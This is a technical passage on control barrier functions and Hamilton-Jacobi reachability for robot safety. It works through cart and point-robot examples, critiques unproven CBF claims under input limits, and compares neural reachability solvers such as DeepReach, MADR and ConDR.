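Whether a function h is a CBF for a bounded set S depends almost entirely on S. Ames and colleagues show that if S is closed and bounded and some controller keeps the system in it, then every h that describes S and has a nonzero gradient on the boundary satisfies the CBF inequality on S for some α. Mestres and Cortés point out that for an unbounded set, one function may be a CBF while another function describing the same set is not.

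A small example shows how. Let dy/dt = −|z|y and dz/dt = 0. The half-plane y ≥ 0 is invariant, because y shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The obvious function h = y falls at the rate |z|y. At any fixed positive y this rate grows without limit as z grows, so no α that depends on h alone can bound it. The function

h = y / ((1 + y)(1 + z²))

describes the same half-plane near its boundary and inside it. It falls at a rate of at most |z|h, and since h is always below 1/(1 + z²), |z| is below 1/√h whenever h is positive. So h falls no faster than √h, and α(s) = √s works.

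The behaviour a CBF permits depends on both h and α, so two CBFs can impose different limits with the same α. Suppose α(s) = s and the point robot is at (0, 7), one unit from the disc. With the signed distance, it can approach the disc at a speed of up to 1. With the squared form, which has value 5 and a gradient of length 6 at that point, the limit is 5/6. At (0, 14) the limits are 8 and 4.8. To match the signed-distance limits, the squared form needs α(s) = 2(s + 4 − 2√(s + 4)).

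No choice of α can make a set safe if it is too large, because α(0) = 0 and so the condition always requires that h can be kept from decreasing at the boundary. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, illustrate this with dx/dt = x + u, |u| ≤ 1 and the constraint x ≤ 2. With h = 2 − x, the largest achievable dh/dt at the boundary is −2 + 1 = −1, so the system leaves the set. The largest safe set is x ≤ 1, where u = −1 can still offset the drift.

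A steeper α lets the system approach the boundary more quickly. At any given state inside S, it also lowers the right-hand side of the plain CBF inequality, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy within the input limits. Kim describes the choice of α as a trade-off, claiming that a steeper α makes the inequality harder to satisfy. That claim is wrong for the plain inequality, but the trade-off does occur in the high-order construction below, where the first α also changes the set.

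### Discrete time

Digital controllers act at separate instants. In discrete time, a CBF B has to offer, from every state with B ≥ 0, some permitted input that gives

B(next state) ≥ αB(state), with 0 ≤ α < 1.

Here α is a number, not a function. After k steps B is at least αᵏ times its starting value, so it stays nonnegative. A larger α now makes the condition stricter, because B may lose at most a fraction 1 − α of its current value in one step. A continuous-time rate a corresponds to α = exp(−aΔt) for a step of length Δt. With α = 0, the condition only requires the next state to be in the set.

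The condition covers only the sampled states. If the robot at (0, 7) could move 6 units in one step, it could land at (0, 1) on the far side of the disc, where the signed distance is again 1. The condition would hold for every permitted α even though the robot had driven through the obstacle. A claim about continuous motion therefore needs a bound on how far the system can move between samples. The condition is also not generally linear in u, because the input enters through the next state. With the squared form of the disc, it is quadratic.

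For systems without a free input, the discrete-time barrier certificate replaces the boundary condition with an inductive one, which requires that if h is nonnegative at one step, it is nonnegative at the next. According to *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), such a certificate exists exactly when the system is safe. If h may be discontinuous, we can construct a certificate for any safe system by letting h be 1 on every state the system can reach and −1 elsewhere. However, writing down this h requires computing the reachable states, which the certificate was meant to avoid.

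### Relative degree and the high-order construction

For the cart with h = p, the CBF inequality is v ≥ −α(p). It does not contain the input, so no input can satisfy it at a state where it fails. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, define the relative degree of h as the number of times h must be differentiated along the motion before the input appears. The point robot's signed distance has relative degree 1 because the robot's input is a velocity, while the cart's position has relative degree 2 because the cart's input is an acceleration. Xiao and Belta's example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. The gap between the cars, minus the required minimum, behaves exactly like the cart's position.

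Their high-order CBF builds the missing derivative into a second function. For relative degree 2,

ψ₀ = h

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁(ψ₀)

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂(ψ₁).

The input appears in ψ₂, and the controller must keep ψ₂ ≥ 0. This means dψ₁/dt ≥ −α₂(ψ₁), so by the comparison argument ψ₁ stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. Then dh/dt ≥ −α₁(h), so h stays nonnegative as well. (The lemma that Xiao and Belta use for this step is printed without the minus sign, but their proof requires and uses it.) The invariant set is the intersection of {ψ₀ ≥ 0} and {ψ₁ ≥ 0}, so the system must start in both.

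Engineers usually choose linear rates, as *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) notes. With α₁(s) = a₁s and α₂(s) = a₂s, the cart has ψ₁ = v + a₁p, and

ψ₂ = u + a₁v + a₂(v + a₁p).

The condition ψ₂ ≥ 0 therefore requires

u ≥ −(a₁ + a₂)v − a₁a₂p.

This would be enough if the brakes had no limit. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states that when inputs are unbounded, any function with the same relative degree throughout the set is a high-order CBF, because a large enough input can always satisfy the last inequality.

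With limited brakes, look at the edge of the set, where v = −a₁p. Substituting this gives

u ≥ (a₁ + a₂)a₁p − a₁a₂p = a₁²p.

The required input grows in proportion to the distance from the wall and exceeds u_max once p > u_max/a₁². This bound does not depend on the second rate, a₂, so no choice of a₂ helps. With u_max = 1 and a₁ = 1, the state p = 4, v = −4 lies on the edge and requires u ≥ 4. The cart needs 8 units to stop but is only 4 from the wall, so it will hit the wall even though ψ₀ and ψ₁ are both nonnegative. At p = 1.5, v = −1.5, the stopping distance is 1.125, so the state is safe, but the certificate still fails because it requires u ≥ 1.5.

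Reducing a₁ moves the states where the condition cannot be satisfied further out, but some always remain because the set contains arbitrarily high speeds. A speed limit v ≥ −v_max removes them if a₁ is small enough. The required input is −a₁v − a₂(v + a₁p), which is at most a₁v_max inside the set, so the condition can be satisfied everywhere when a₁ ≤ u_max/v_max. The speed limit is itself easy to enforce.

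The high-order construction fails for some constraints even with unlimited inputs. Suppose the cart must stay in the corridor −1 ≤ p ≤ 1, and let h = 1 − p². In the middle of the corridor, the gradient of h with respect to p is zero, so the input drops out of ψ₂, which becomes −2v² + α₂(α₁(1)). If the cart is moving fast enough, this is negative for every input. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which no candidate that keeps the output within a band meets the definition. For the cart, treating the two walls as separate constraints at least makes each condition depend on the input again.

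### Functions that respect the input limit

The stopping distance leads to a better function for the cart:

h = p − v²/(2u_max) when v < 0, and h = p when v ≥ 0.

The two pieces of h join with a continuous gradient, and the region h ≥ 0 is the cart's largest safe set. Full braking holds h constant when v < 0, and h changes at rate v when v ≥ 0. Some input therefore always keeps h from decreasing, so h is a CBF on this whole set for every α.

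With α(s) = as, the inequality for v < 0 is v(1 − u/u_max) ≥ −ah, or equivalently u ≥ u_max(1 − ah/|v|). This lower bound never exceeds u_max. For a = 1, u_max = 1 and a cart approaching at speed 4, the bound is −1 at p = 16, which does not restrict the input. It rises to 0.5 at p = 10 and to 1 at p = 8, the last point where the cart can brake in time. The input still jumps if the controller brakes no more than necessary and then releases the brake when the cart comes to rest at the wall.

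Ames and colleagues derive such functions from a fixed evasive manoeuvre. They define h(x) as the lowest margin the system reaches if it starts at x and performs the manoeuvre from then on. For the cart, if the margin is the position p and the manoeuvre is to apply u_max, h is the function above. The method also works for other systems, but a poor manoeuvre may give a smaller safe set, and h often has to be computed by simulation.

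Agrawal and Panagou instead remove states from the original set until the rest can be kept safe. They define

b₁(x) = inf over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α₀(h(x))],

which uses the worst permitted input. Wherever h = 0 and b₁ ≥ 0, no permitted input can make h fall. So a controller only has to keep b₁ nonnegative, and if it cannot, one repeats the step with b₁ in place of h. High-order CBFs are the special case in which the input doesn't yet appear in the bracket.

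In their example dx/dt = x + u with h = 2 − x, choosing α₀(s) = ks gives b₁ = −x − 1 + k(2 − x). With k = 2, b₁ = 3(1 − x), and the construction finds the largest safe set, x ≤ 1, in one step. With k = 1 it gives the smaller set x ≤ 0.5. With k = 3 it gives x ≤ 1.25, but the condition fails because the system cannot stay in that set. The method only produces candidates, so someone still has to check the final inequality for each one.

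### Kim's critique

The CBF theorem states that if h is a CBF, then S is safe. Kim's 2026 review argues that many robotics papers assume h is a CBF and prove only that safety follows. Kim calls h a candidate if it is differentiable and its nonnegative region lies in the allowed set. A candidate becomes a valid CBF only when someone has shown that, at every point in the claimed set, some input within the real limits satisfies the inequality. Without this proof, the guarantee is only that the system is safe if a safe controller exists.

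Kim describes a typical flawed argument for safety. A paper states its theory for a general control-affine system, proposes the squared distance to an obstacle as the barrier function h, puts the barrier inequality into an optimisation program that runs at every control step, and concludes that the robot is safe. But at a state where no permitted input satisfies the inequality, the program has no solution and the controller is undefined. The experiments do not test this case because they use a robot whose input is its velocity, and such a robot can always stop instantly.

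Kim calls a system passively safe if the set is invariant under zero input. The point robot is passively safe with respect to any stationary obstacle, and so is a robot arm if its joints follow commanded velocities perfectly. A real arm has inertia, so its passive safety also depends on how well its low-level controller tracks those commands. If the obstacles move, standing still is no longer enough, and a proof needs a bound on their speed.

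Kim simulated 100 trials per setting, each with ten discs of radius 0.4 metres in a square of side 10 metres. The velocity-controlled point robot and the arm never collided, whether the controller used a CBF or only required the next state to be free of collision. A robot with inertia and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² collided in 87 to 93% of trials when the controller applied the analogous constraint two steps ahead. At 5 m/s, this robot needs 2.5 metres to stop but travels only 0.1 metres in two steps of 0.01 seconds, so the constraint takes effect much too late.

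With a high-order CBF and equal linear rates a₁ = a₂, the percentage of trials with a collision depended strongly on the rate and the speed limit, as shown in the table.

| Rates a₁ = a₂ | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 74 |

The zeros in the table do not certify safety, as Kim acknowledges. A hundred trials without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. The cart's rule a₁v_max ≤ u_max doesn't predict the table either. It allows a rate of 4 at 1 m/s, where 17% of trials ended in a collision, and rules out a rate of 2 at 5 m/s, where none did. The rule was for one wall and motion along a line, whereas these robots move in a plane among ten obstacles and may face several constraints at once. A setting without a valid proof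 can also pass a hundred random trials if none visits a bad state.

### Which claims survive

The invariance theorems still hold, since Kim disputes only how people apply them. Ames and colleagues' definition accounts for input limits because it takes the supremum over the permitted inputs. Their basic optimisation program, however, assumes unlimited inputs, and its guarantee holds only under that assumption. Xiao and Belta's theorem is also sound as a conditional statement. They recognised the conflict with input limits in 2019 and proposed scaling down the class-K functions to reduce it. This fits the pattern in Kim's table but still requires a check for each system.

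In cruise control, whether a function is a CBF can depend on the braking limit. Ames and colleagues use the function D − τv, the distance to the car in front minus a fixed number of seconds times one's own speed. Agrawal and Panagou find that the same form is not a CBF when τ = 1.8 seconds and braking is limited to a quarter of gravity. Ignoring air and rolling resistance, full braking raises the function at 1.8 × 2.45 ≈ 4.4 m/s, while the difference in speed lowers it. The condition therefore fails on the boundary once the car is more than 4.4 m/s faster than the one in front. The function remains valid with stronger brakes or a small enough speed difference, but readers can't tell from the name "CBF" alone which case applies.

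A lack of collisions in demonstrations on velocity-controlled robots is evidence only about velocity-controlled robots, not about robots that need room to stop. These demonstrations can still test other things, such as whether a distance function follows an awkward shape closely or can be computed fast enough.

Kim asks authors to state the safe set, the domain, and whether the claim concerns continuous or sampled time, and to check that the inequality has a permitted solution throughout. A reader also needs the model, any bound on disturbances, and why the controller's trajectories are well defined. For the cart, the model is dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u with |u| ≤ u_max, assumed to hold exactly in continuous time. If the cart starts with either v ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0, or v < 0 and h = p − v²/(2u_max) ≥ 0, then any locally Lipschitz controller that respects the input limit and chooses u ≥ u_max(1 −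 ah/|v|) whenever v < 0 keeps p ≥ 0 for all later time.

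## Computing the largest safe set with level-set methods

For the cart, a few lines of algebra gave a CBF whose nonnegative region is the largest safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes such a function numerically from the margin function and the dynamics, without a candidate to start from. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) points out that the method handles general nonlinear systems, inputs and disturbances, and sets of any shape. Its weakness is that computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

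### A game between controller and disturbance

Let the system obey dx/dt = f(x, u, d), where the controller chooses u, and d stands for wind, modelling errors or another vehicle. The theory treats the disturbance as an opponent who always makes the worst permitted choice. The safety value function is the lowest margin that then occurs within the next τ units of time:

V(τ, x) = max over u, min over d, of the lowest c(x(s)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ τ.

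It uses the lowest margin rather than the average because a trajectory that enters the failure set F even briefly has failed.

If V(τ, x) < 0, the opponent can force the system into F within time τ, whatever the controller does. These states form the backward reachable tube. A longer horizon leaves more time for something to go wrong, so as τ grows V can only fall and the tube can only grow. If V stops changing, its limit V(x) covers all later time, and the region V ≥ 0 is the largest safe set S*. (With a disturbance, S* is the largest set in which some controller can keep the system against every permitted d.)

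A positive value for a finite horizon is a much weaker guarantee, because it covers only the time up to that horizon. With u_max = 1, the cart at p = 4 and v = −4 hits the wall after 1.17 units of time even under full braking, yet its value for τ = 1 is +0.5. Many of the experiments described below use a horizon of one second.

The game must also specify what each player knows. Usually the disturbance may react to the controller's present and past inputs but not to future ones. The CMU Intent Lab explains that this gives the disturbance a small advantage, which makes the unsafe set slightly larger. The advantage matters only when the effects of the control u and the disturbance d interact. For example, the order of choice makes no difference if a rate of change is the sum u + d, but if it is the product ud and each player chooses −1 or 1, whoever chooses second decides the sign.

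With a disturbance d, the cart's dynamics become dv/dt = u + d, where |d| ≤ d_max < u_max. The worst disturbance cancels part of the braking, so the stopping distance becomes v²/(2(u_max − d_max)). With u_max = 1 and d_max = 0.5, a cart approaching at speed 4 needs 16 units of distance to stop, compared with 8 without the disturbance.

### The recursion on a small grid

In discrete time, dynamic programming computes V one step at a time. It starts with V₀ = c and repeats

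Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{c(x), max over u, min over d, of Vₖ(next state)}.

The lowest margin over k + 1 steps is either the present margin or the lowest margin over the k steps that follow.

This example uses the undisturbed cart with u_max = 1, time steps of length 1 and inputs −1, 0 and 1. The velocity is a whole number from −4 to 4, and the position is a multiple of 0.5. Under constant acceleration, the next state is (p + v + u/2, v + u). The value stays at p when v ≥ 0, and when v < 0 each sweep over the grid gives p minus the distance shown in the table.

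| Velocity | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 | v²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| −4 | 0 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |

At v = −2, for example, full braking takes the cart to p − 1.5 with velocity −1, so V₁ = p − 1.5. In the second sweep, the value at that state is (p − 1.5) − 0.5, so V₂ = p − 2. Later sweeps don't change the value because the cart has stopped by then.

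After four sweeps the distances equal v²/2, and the region V ≥ 0 is the parabola from the first section, sampled at whole-number velocities. For the state p = 4, v = −4, the successive values of V are 4, 0.5, −2, −3.5 and −4, which are the positions of a fully braking cart initially and after each step. The value becomes negative in the second sweep, which corresponds to the impact between the first and second steps.

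In this example, every next state falls on a grid point. Normally the solver has to interpolate between grid points, which adds an error that shrinks as the grid becomes finer.

### The variational inequality

Letting the time step go to zero turns the recursion into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

max{∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − c(x)} = 0, with V(0, x) = c(x),

where H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

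The Hamiltonian H is the highest rate of change of V that the controller can guarantee. The equation requires both terms in the maximum to be at most zero and at least one to equal zero. The second term is at most zero because the lowest margin ahead cannot exceed the present one. Where V < c, the lowest margin lies in the future and the second term is negative, so the first term must be zero and V changes with τ at the rate H.

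The cart's converged function V, which is the stopping-distance CBF from the previous section, passes this test. For v < 0, V is below c = p and no longer changes with τ, so H must be zero, and full braking does keep V constant. For v ≥ 0, V = c and H is at least v, so the first term is not positive.

V generally has kinks where its gradient doesn't exist, for instance where a different obstacle becomes the critical one. Many functions satisfy the equation wherever they are differentiable, and extra inequalities at the kinks single out one of them, the viscosity solution. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the zero sublevel set of such a viscosity solution is the reachable set, and implemented an algorithm based on this result. The algorithm is called a level-set method because it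 stores a function on a fixed grid and reads the boundary off its zero level, which lets the boundary split or merge without special treatment.

The tube does not depend on which margin function describes F. If φ is strictly increasing with φ(0) = 0, replacing c by φ(c) turns V into φ(V), because increasing functions preserve minima and maxima. The squared form and the signed distance of the disc therefore give the same safe set, but the values and gradients of V differ.

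### What a grid costs

With 100 grid points per dimension, the cart needs 10⁴ cells, a system with four state variables needs 10⁸, one with six needs 10¹², and a quadrotor model with 13 would need 10²⁶. At eight bytes per value, one copy of V takes 0.8 gigabytes in four dimensions and 8 terabytes in six, and every sweep visits every cell. Halving the number of points per dimension still leaves about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ cells in six dimensions. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at fewer than six state variables.

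Some problems can be solved with fewer variables than their full state has. Two aircraft flying at constant speed in a plane have six state variables, but whether they can avoid a collision depends only on their relative position and heading. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) solved this three-variable game on a grid with 81 points per dimension, about 531,000 cells, and used the result to check neural solutions of the six-variable version.

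A good initial guess can also save sweeps. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima et al., 2026) starts the recursion from an approximate CBF instead of c. If the recursion converges, it gives a safe set, though possibly one smaller than S*. Before convergence, the set can temporarily grow to include unsafe states. One variant therefore only lets values decrease until the set is invariant, then lets the set expand. The paper uses it to adapt to new obstacles and wind while a robot is moving. Even this variant can't protect a robot already in a state that a new obstacle has made unsafe, and all the variants still need a grid.

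### Neural solvers

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2020, replaces the grid with a neural network V_θ(τ, x). Training draws random states and times, computes the network's derivatives by automatic differentiation, and inserts them into the variational inequality. The loss measures how far the left side, called the residual, is from zero, so training needs no solved examples. Training starts at short horizons and gradually extends them, because values at long horizons depend on those at short ones. A later version outputs c(x) + τN(τ, x), where N is the network, so it satisfies the condition at τ = 0 exactly.

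The number of weights doesn't have to grow exponentially with the dimension, but a small average residual at sampled points does not prove that V_θ is close to V everywhere.

Training must also evaluate H at every sample. This is easy for control-affine dynamics with separate limits on each input, because the best value of each input is one of its limits. For systems without a formula for the best inputs, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) solve the max-min problem numerically in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, training does not have to differentiate through that solution. They tested systems with 2 to 50 state variables, and in the two-variable case the volume of the tube was within 0.11% of the volume from the grid solution.

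MADR, by Teoh and colleagues, adds training labels from simulated games. From each sampled state, it tries 100 variations of an input sequence and refines the best one over ten rounds, while the opponent's moves come from the gradient of the current V_θ. The lowest margin along the best trajectory becomes the label. A second data set reverses the players' roles. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, training took 3.6 hours for a six-variable chase between two ground robots, 4.2 hours for a 13-variable quadrotor in wind, and 5.4 hours for a 20-variable chase between drones. Plain DeepReach took 1.5 to 3.5 hours.

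In 100,000 simulated quadrotor flights, MADR had a safe rate of 98.9%, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS, an adversarial reinforcement-learning method. In the six-variable chase, the true tube of unsafe states fills 7.51% of the tested region. MADR's tube fills 7.82%, DeepReach's 4.60% and ISAACS's 0.37%. The reported overlaps with the exact solution are high for all three methods (0.997, 0.969 and 0.928), but they are consistent with these volumes only if they measure the overlap of the safe sets. The overlaps of the unsafe sets can be at most about 0.96, 0.61 and 0.05, and the ISAACS tube must miss at least 95% of the unsafe states.

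As with smoothed margin functions, a V_θ that is too high is much worse than one that is too low, but the DeepReach loss penalises both errors equally. Givens and colleagues designed ConDR to learn a subsolution, a function that lies at or below V. Its output is the margin c(x) minus τ times a positive quantity, so it can never exceed c(x). Its loss pushes ∂V/∂τ − H down to −ε instead of zero, which leaves room for approximation errors. Another term keeps training from converging to a solution in which every state is unsafe. They prove that the exact solution of this shifted problem lies between V − ετ and V. In most of their tests ε is 0.02 and the horizon is 1, so the exact solution would be at most 0.02 below V. For comparison, the aircraft count as colliding at a distance of 0.25.

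The table shows results for the two aircraft. "Collisions" includes only those from starting states that the grid solution had confirmed as safe. In these tests, the aircraft faces a learned pursuer, and each method overrides a controller that flies straight ahead.

| Measure | Variables | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states labelled safe | 3 | 0.22% | 2.66% | 0.09% |
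| Unsafe states labelled safe | 6 | 1.23% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
| Safe states labelled unsafe | 3 | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.71% |
| Safe states labelled unsafe | 6 | 0.32% | 0.40% | 0.65% |
| Collisions | 3 | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Collisions | 6 | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without any override, the collision rates were 21.5% and 16.0%. In the six-variable case, ConDR mislabelled only 0.06% of the unsafe states but still collided in 7.8% of trials where a perfect controller would have avoided a collision. A likely reason is that the override begins only when V_θ reaches zero. After that, almost every input has to be right, but the inputs come from the gradient of V_θ, which can be wrong even where the sign of V_θ is right.

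ConDR also had the fewest collisions on larger systems that had no grid solution. For three cars with nine variables in total, the collision rate was 15.5% without an override, 12.6% with DeepReach, and 4.2% with ConDR. For a 13-variable quadrotor, the rates were 8.5%, 8.1%, and 5.2%. Collisions may have been unavoidable from some starting states, so the lowest achievable rate is unknown.

A simpler alternative would be to train DeepReach as usual and then require a higher threshold, such as V_θ ≥ 0.03 instead of V_θ ≥ 0. Givens and colleagues tested this by adjusting the thresholds so that each method missed at most 1% of the unsafe states. The tubes of DeepReach and ConDR then had almost the same volume. They filled 0.0900 and 0.0882 of the state space with three variables, and 0.0760 and 0.0763 with six. Shifting the threshold after training could therefore provide much of ConDR's advantage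 in labelling. The difference was larger in closed loop. With three variables, the shifted baselines also reached zero collisions, but they intervened 60 to 80% more often than ConDR.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the gradient of V_θ and returns to the discrete recursion. The method chooses each input by simulating one step with that input at its upper limit and one at its lower limit, then comparing the values of the next states. For the cart at p = 4 and v = −4, the converged value after one step is −4 with full braking and −13 with full acceleration towards the wall, so the method picks braking. It also divides the horizon into windows and trains them from last to first, using each finished window as a fixed boundary condition for the one before it.

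They tested a 13-variable quadrotor that had to fly through a gate. Of the states from which their controller failed, their method had labelled 0.14% as safe. The figure was 1.95% for a DeepReach version with simulated labels and 67.7% for ISAACS. Training took about one hour, compared with four for the DeepReach version and six for ISAACS, but they attribute most of the saving to their software. On networks with 40 and 80 variables, their method wrongly predicted success for 2.3% and 2.1% of the states from which success was impossible, about the same as the DeepReach version. These networks have an exact solution only because they can be split into simple parts, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on an 80-variable robot whose parts all interact.

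### Discounting and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could estimate V from sampled transitions without a formula for the dynamics. But the plain recursion has false solutions. If the margin is never below −100, the constant function V = −100 satisfies the recursion, which would make every state unsafe. A grid solver avoids these solutions by starting from V₀ = c, but a neural network starts from arbitrary values.

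In 2019, Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted recursion, here without a disturbance:

V(x) = (1 − γ)c(x) + γ min{c(x), max over u of V(next state)}, with 0 < γ < 1.

If two guesses for V differ by at most e everywhere, they differ by at most γe after one update. The update is therefore a contraction, so the equation for V has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this guarantees that temporal-difference learning converges to that solution. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate part of the way towards the value that the right side of the equation gives for a sampled transition. Convergence is harder to establish with a neural network, because one update changes the values of many states at once.

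*λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that γ can be read as the probability that an episode continues, and that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. For any smaller γ, the solution takes the lowest margin within each horizon and averages it over horizons of random length. Short horizons leave out later failures, so the discounted value is never below V and can label unsafe states as safe.

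For the small cart at v = −4, the smallest position with a nonnegative value should be 8, but the zero level lies at 6.60 with γ = 0.9 and at 7.85 with γ = 0.99. At p = 7, the discounted value for γ = 0.9 is +0.40, although the cart can no longer stop in time. Averaging also makes the zero level depend on the margin function, and a steeper margin inside the failure set moves the zero level closer to the true boundary.

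Other formulas avoid this bias. The control barrier-value function, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplies the margin at time s by exp(λs) before taking the minimum. This factor is positive, so it changes the size of V but not its sign. Tonkens and colleagues note that the construction works only for finite horizons when λ > 0. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) describes the minimum discounted reward, a variant that also gives a contraction.

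Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction without discounting. They work backwards through time in slices and solve

W(x) = min{c(x), (1 − β)V_later(x) + β max over u of W(x + f(x, u)Δs)}

for the current slice W. Here V_later is the slice just finished, Δt is the time between slices, Δs is the length of a simulated step, and β = Δt/(Δt + Δs). Because V_later is already known, two guesses for W move closer by the factor β at each update. The authors prove that the result converges to the exact undiscounted V as both step lengths go to zero.

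In their tests, two error measures ranked Contract2Reach and DeepReach with simulated labels in opposite orders. On a network with 40 variables, 3.04% of the states that Contract2Reach classified as safe failed, compared with 0.25% for DeepReach. But on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space, DeepReach produced the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 and Contract2Reach on 27. Errors on these slices barely affect the first measure because the slices take up a negligible share of the volume in 40 dimensions.

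### In what sense a value function is a CBF

If V is the exact, converged and undiscounted solution, the recursion implies that V(x) is at most the worst-case value of V at the next state under the best input. So from every state with V ≥ 0, some input keeps V from falling, whatever the disturbance. The discrete-time CBF condition requires only that V keep a fraction α of its value, so V satisfies it for every permitted α. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for general nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances.

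The same holds in continuous time wherever V is differentiable. Once V no longer changes with τ, the variational inequality gives H ≥ 0, so some input makes dV/dt at least zero and therefore at least −α(V). At its kinks, V is a CBF only in a generalised sense, because the definition requires differentiability everywhere.

V also meets the stricter condition in the early CBF definitions, so every smaller set {V ≥ k} with k > 0 is invariant too. A controller can still let V fall at the rate α(V). Tonkens and colleagues point out that computing a function that meets the stricter condition can take more iterations than safety requires.

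Values for a finite horizon don't qualify automatically. On the small grid, V₁ is 0.5 at p = 4 and v = −4, but the best input leads to a state where V₁ is −2.

To use V without a formula for the dynamics, Oh and colleagues learn a function of the state, the input and the disturbance:

Q(x, u, d) = min{c(x), V(next state)}.

Comparing Q with αV(x) shows whether an input is acceptable, so no model is needed at run time. A controller network is trained to raise Q while a disturbance network is trained to lower it, with discounting to stabilise the learning. Another disturbance network is then trained against many saved controllers, because one trained against a single controller may fail to exploit the weaknesses of others.

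Their first test is an inverted pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. They compare the learned function with a hand-derived CBF that assumes a fixed braking manoeuvre. When the pendulum is upright, this CBF allows an angular velocity of only 0.98 radians per second, although full braking can keep the pendulum within the limit at up to about 3.03. The second figure comes from integrating their equations of motion under the worst disturbance. The learned safe region was much larger than the CBF's and nearly matched a grid solution.

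The second test is a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables and pushes of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the learned Q, in 38% with a filter that switched to a backup controller only at the last moment, and in 16% without a filter. Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. That bound applies only to the learned disturbance used in the trials, and a stronger one might exist.

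### What remains when the solution is only approximate

The theorem about V does not extend to a network that only approximates V. A proof that V_θ differs from V by at most e everywhere would show that every state with V_θ ≥ e lies in S*, but not that these states form a safe set. For the cart with u_max = 1, the region p ≥ 8, v ≥ −4 lies inside S*, yet a cart at p = 8 that is moving towards the wall leaves the region immediately. To use V_θ as a CBF, one also has to prove the CBF inequality for V_θ itself.

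A bound on the residual gives a guarantee for a finite horizon. Givens and colleagues show that if V_θ ≤ c, V_θ = c at τ = 0, and ∂V_θ/∂τ − H never exceeds δ, then V_θ is at most V + δT for a horizon T. Every state with V_θ > δT is therefore outside the true tube. They estimated δ from 200,000 random points for each system, getting 0.004 for the three-variable aircraft problem and 0.158 for the 13-variable quadrotor. These bounds hold on 99% of the sampled domain with 99.9% confidence, but the theorem requires them to hold everywhere, so the result is not a proof.

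It is also possible to test the controller instead of the function. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, draw random states from the claimed set, simulate the controller from each one and count the failures. Feng and colleagues require a failure rate of at most 1% with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. By the calculation for repeated trials in the first section, this takes 2,292 runs without a failure. On the quadrotor with the gate, they could certify 3.65% of the state space this way, while their controller succeeded from 4.8% of it. They could not certify any of the state space for the two methods they compared it with.

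Such a test covers only the disturbances in the simulations, unless one adds a further argument. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray assume a known bound on how far any permitted disturbance can push the robot off its simulated path, and require that much extra clearance. They also correct for trying several thresholds, because testing many sets and keeping the best would otherwise overstate the confidence.

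The resulting guarantee applies to a state drawn at random from the set, but the states reached in operation are not random. When the nominal controller keeps pushing the system towards the failure set, the filter holds it near the boundary, where the 1% of states that fail may be concentrated.

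## Building a certificate with polynomials or neural networks

The value function describes the largest safe set, but a grid can represent it only for systems with up to about six state variables. A smaller safe set is often good enough. To find one, an engineer chooses a form for h, usually a polynomial or a neural network, and searches for coefficients that satisfy the conditions for a barrier certificate or a CBF.

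### Sums of squares

All these conditions require some function to be nonnegative on some set. Checking this for a general polynomial is NP-hard, so polynomial methods test whether the polynomial is a sum of squares, which is a stricter condition but easier to check. A polynomial p is a sum of squares if p = q₁² + … + q_k² for some polynomials q₁, …, q_k, so it is never negative. Some nonnegative polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are not sums of squares.

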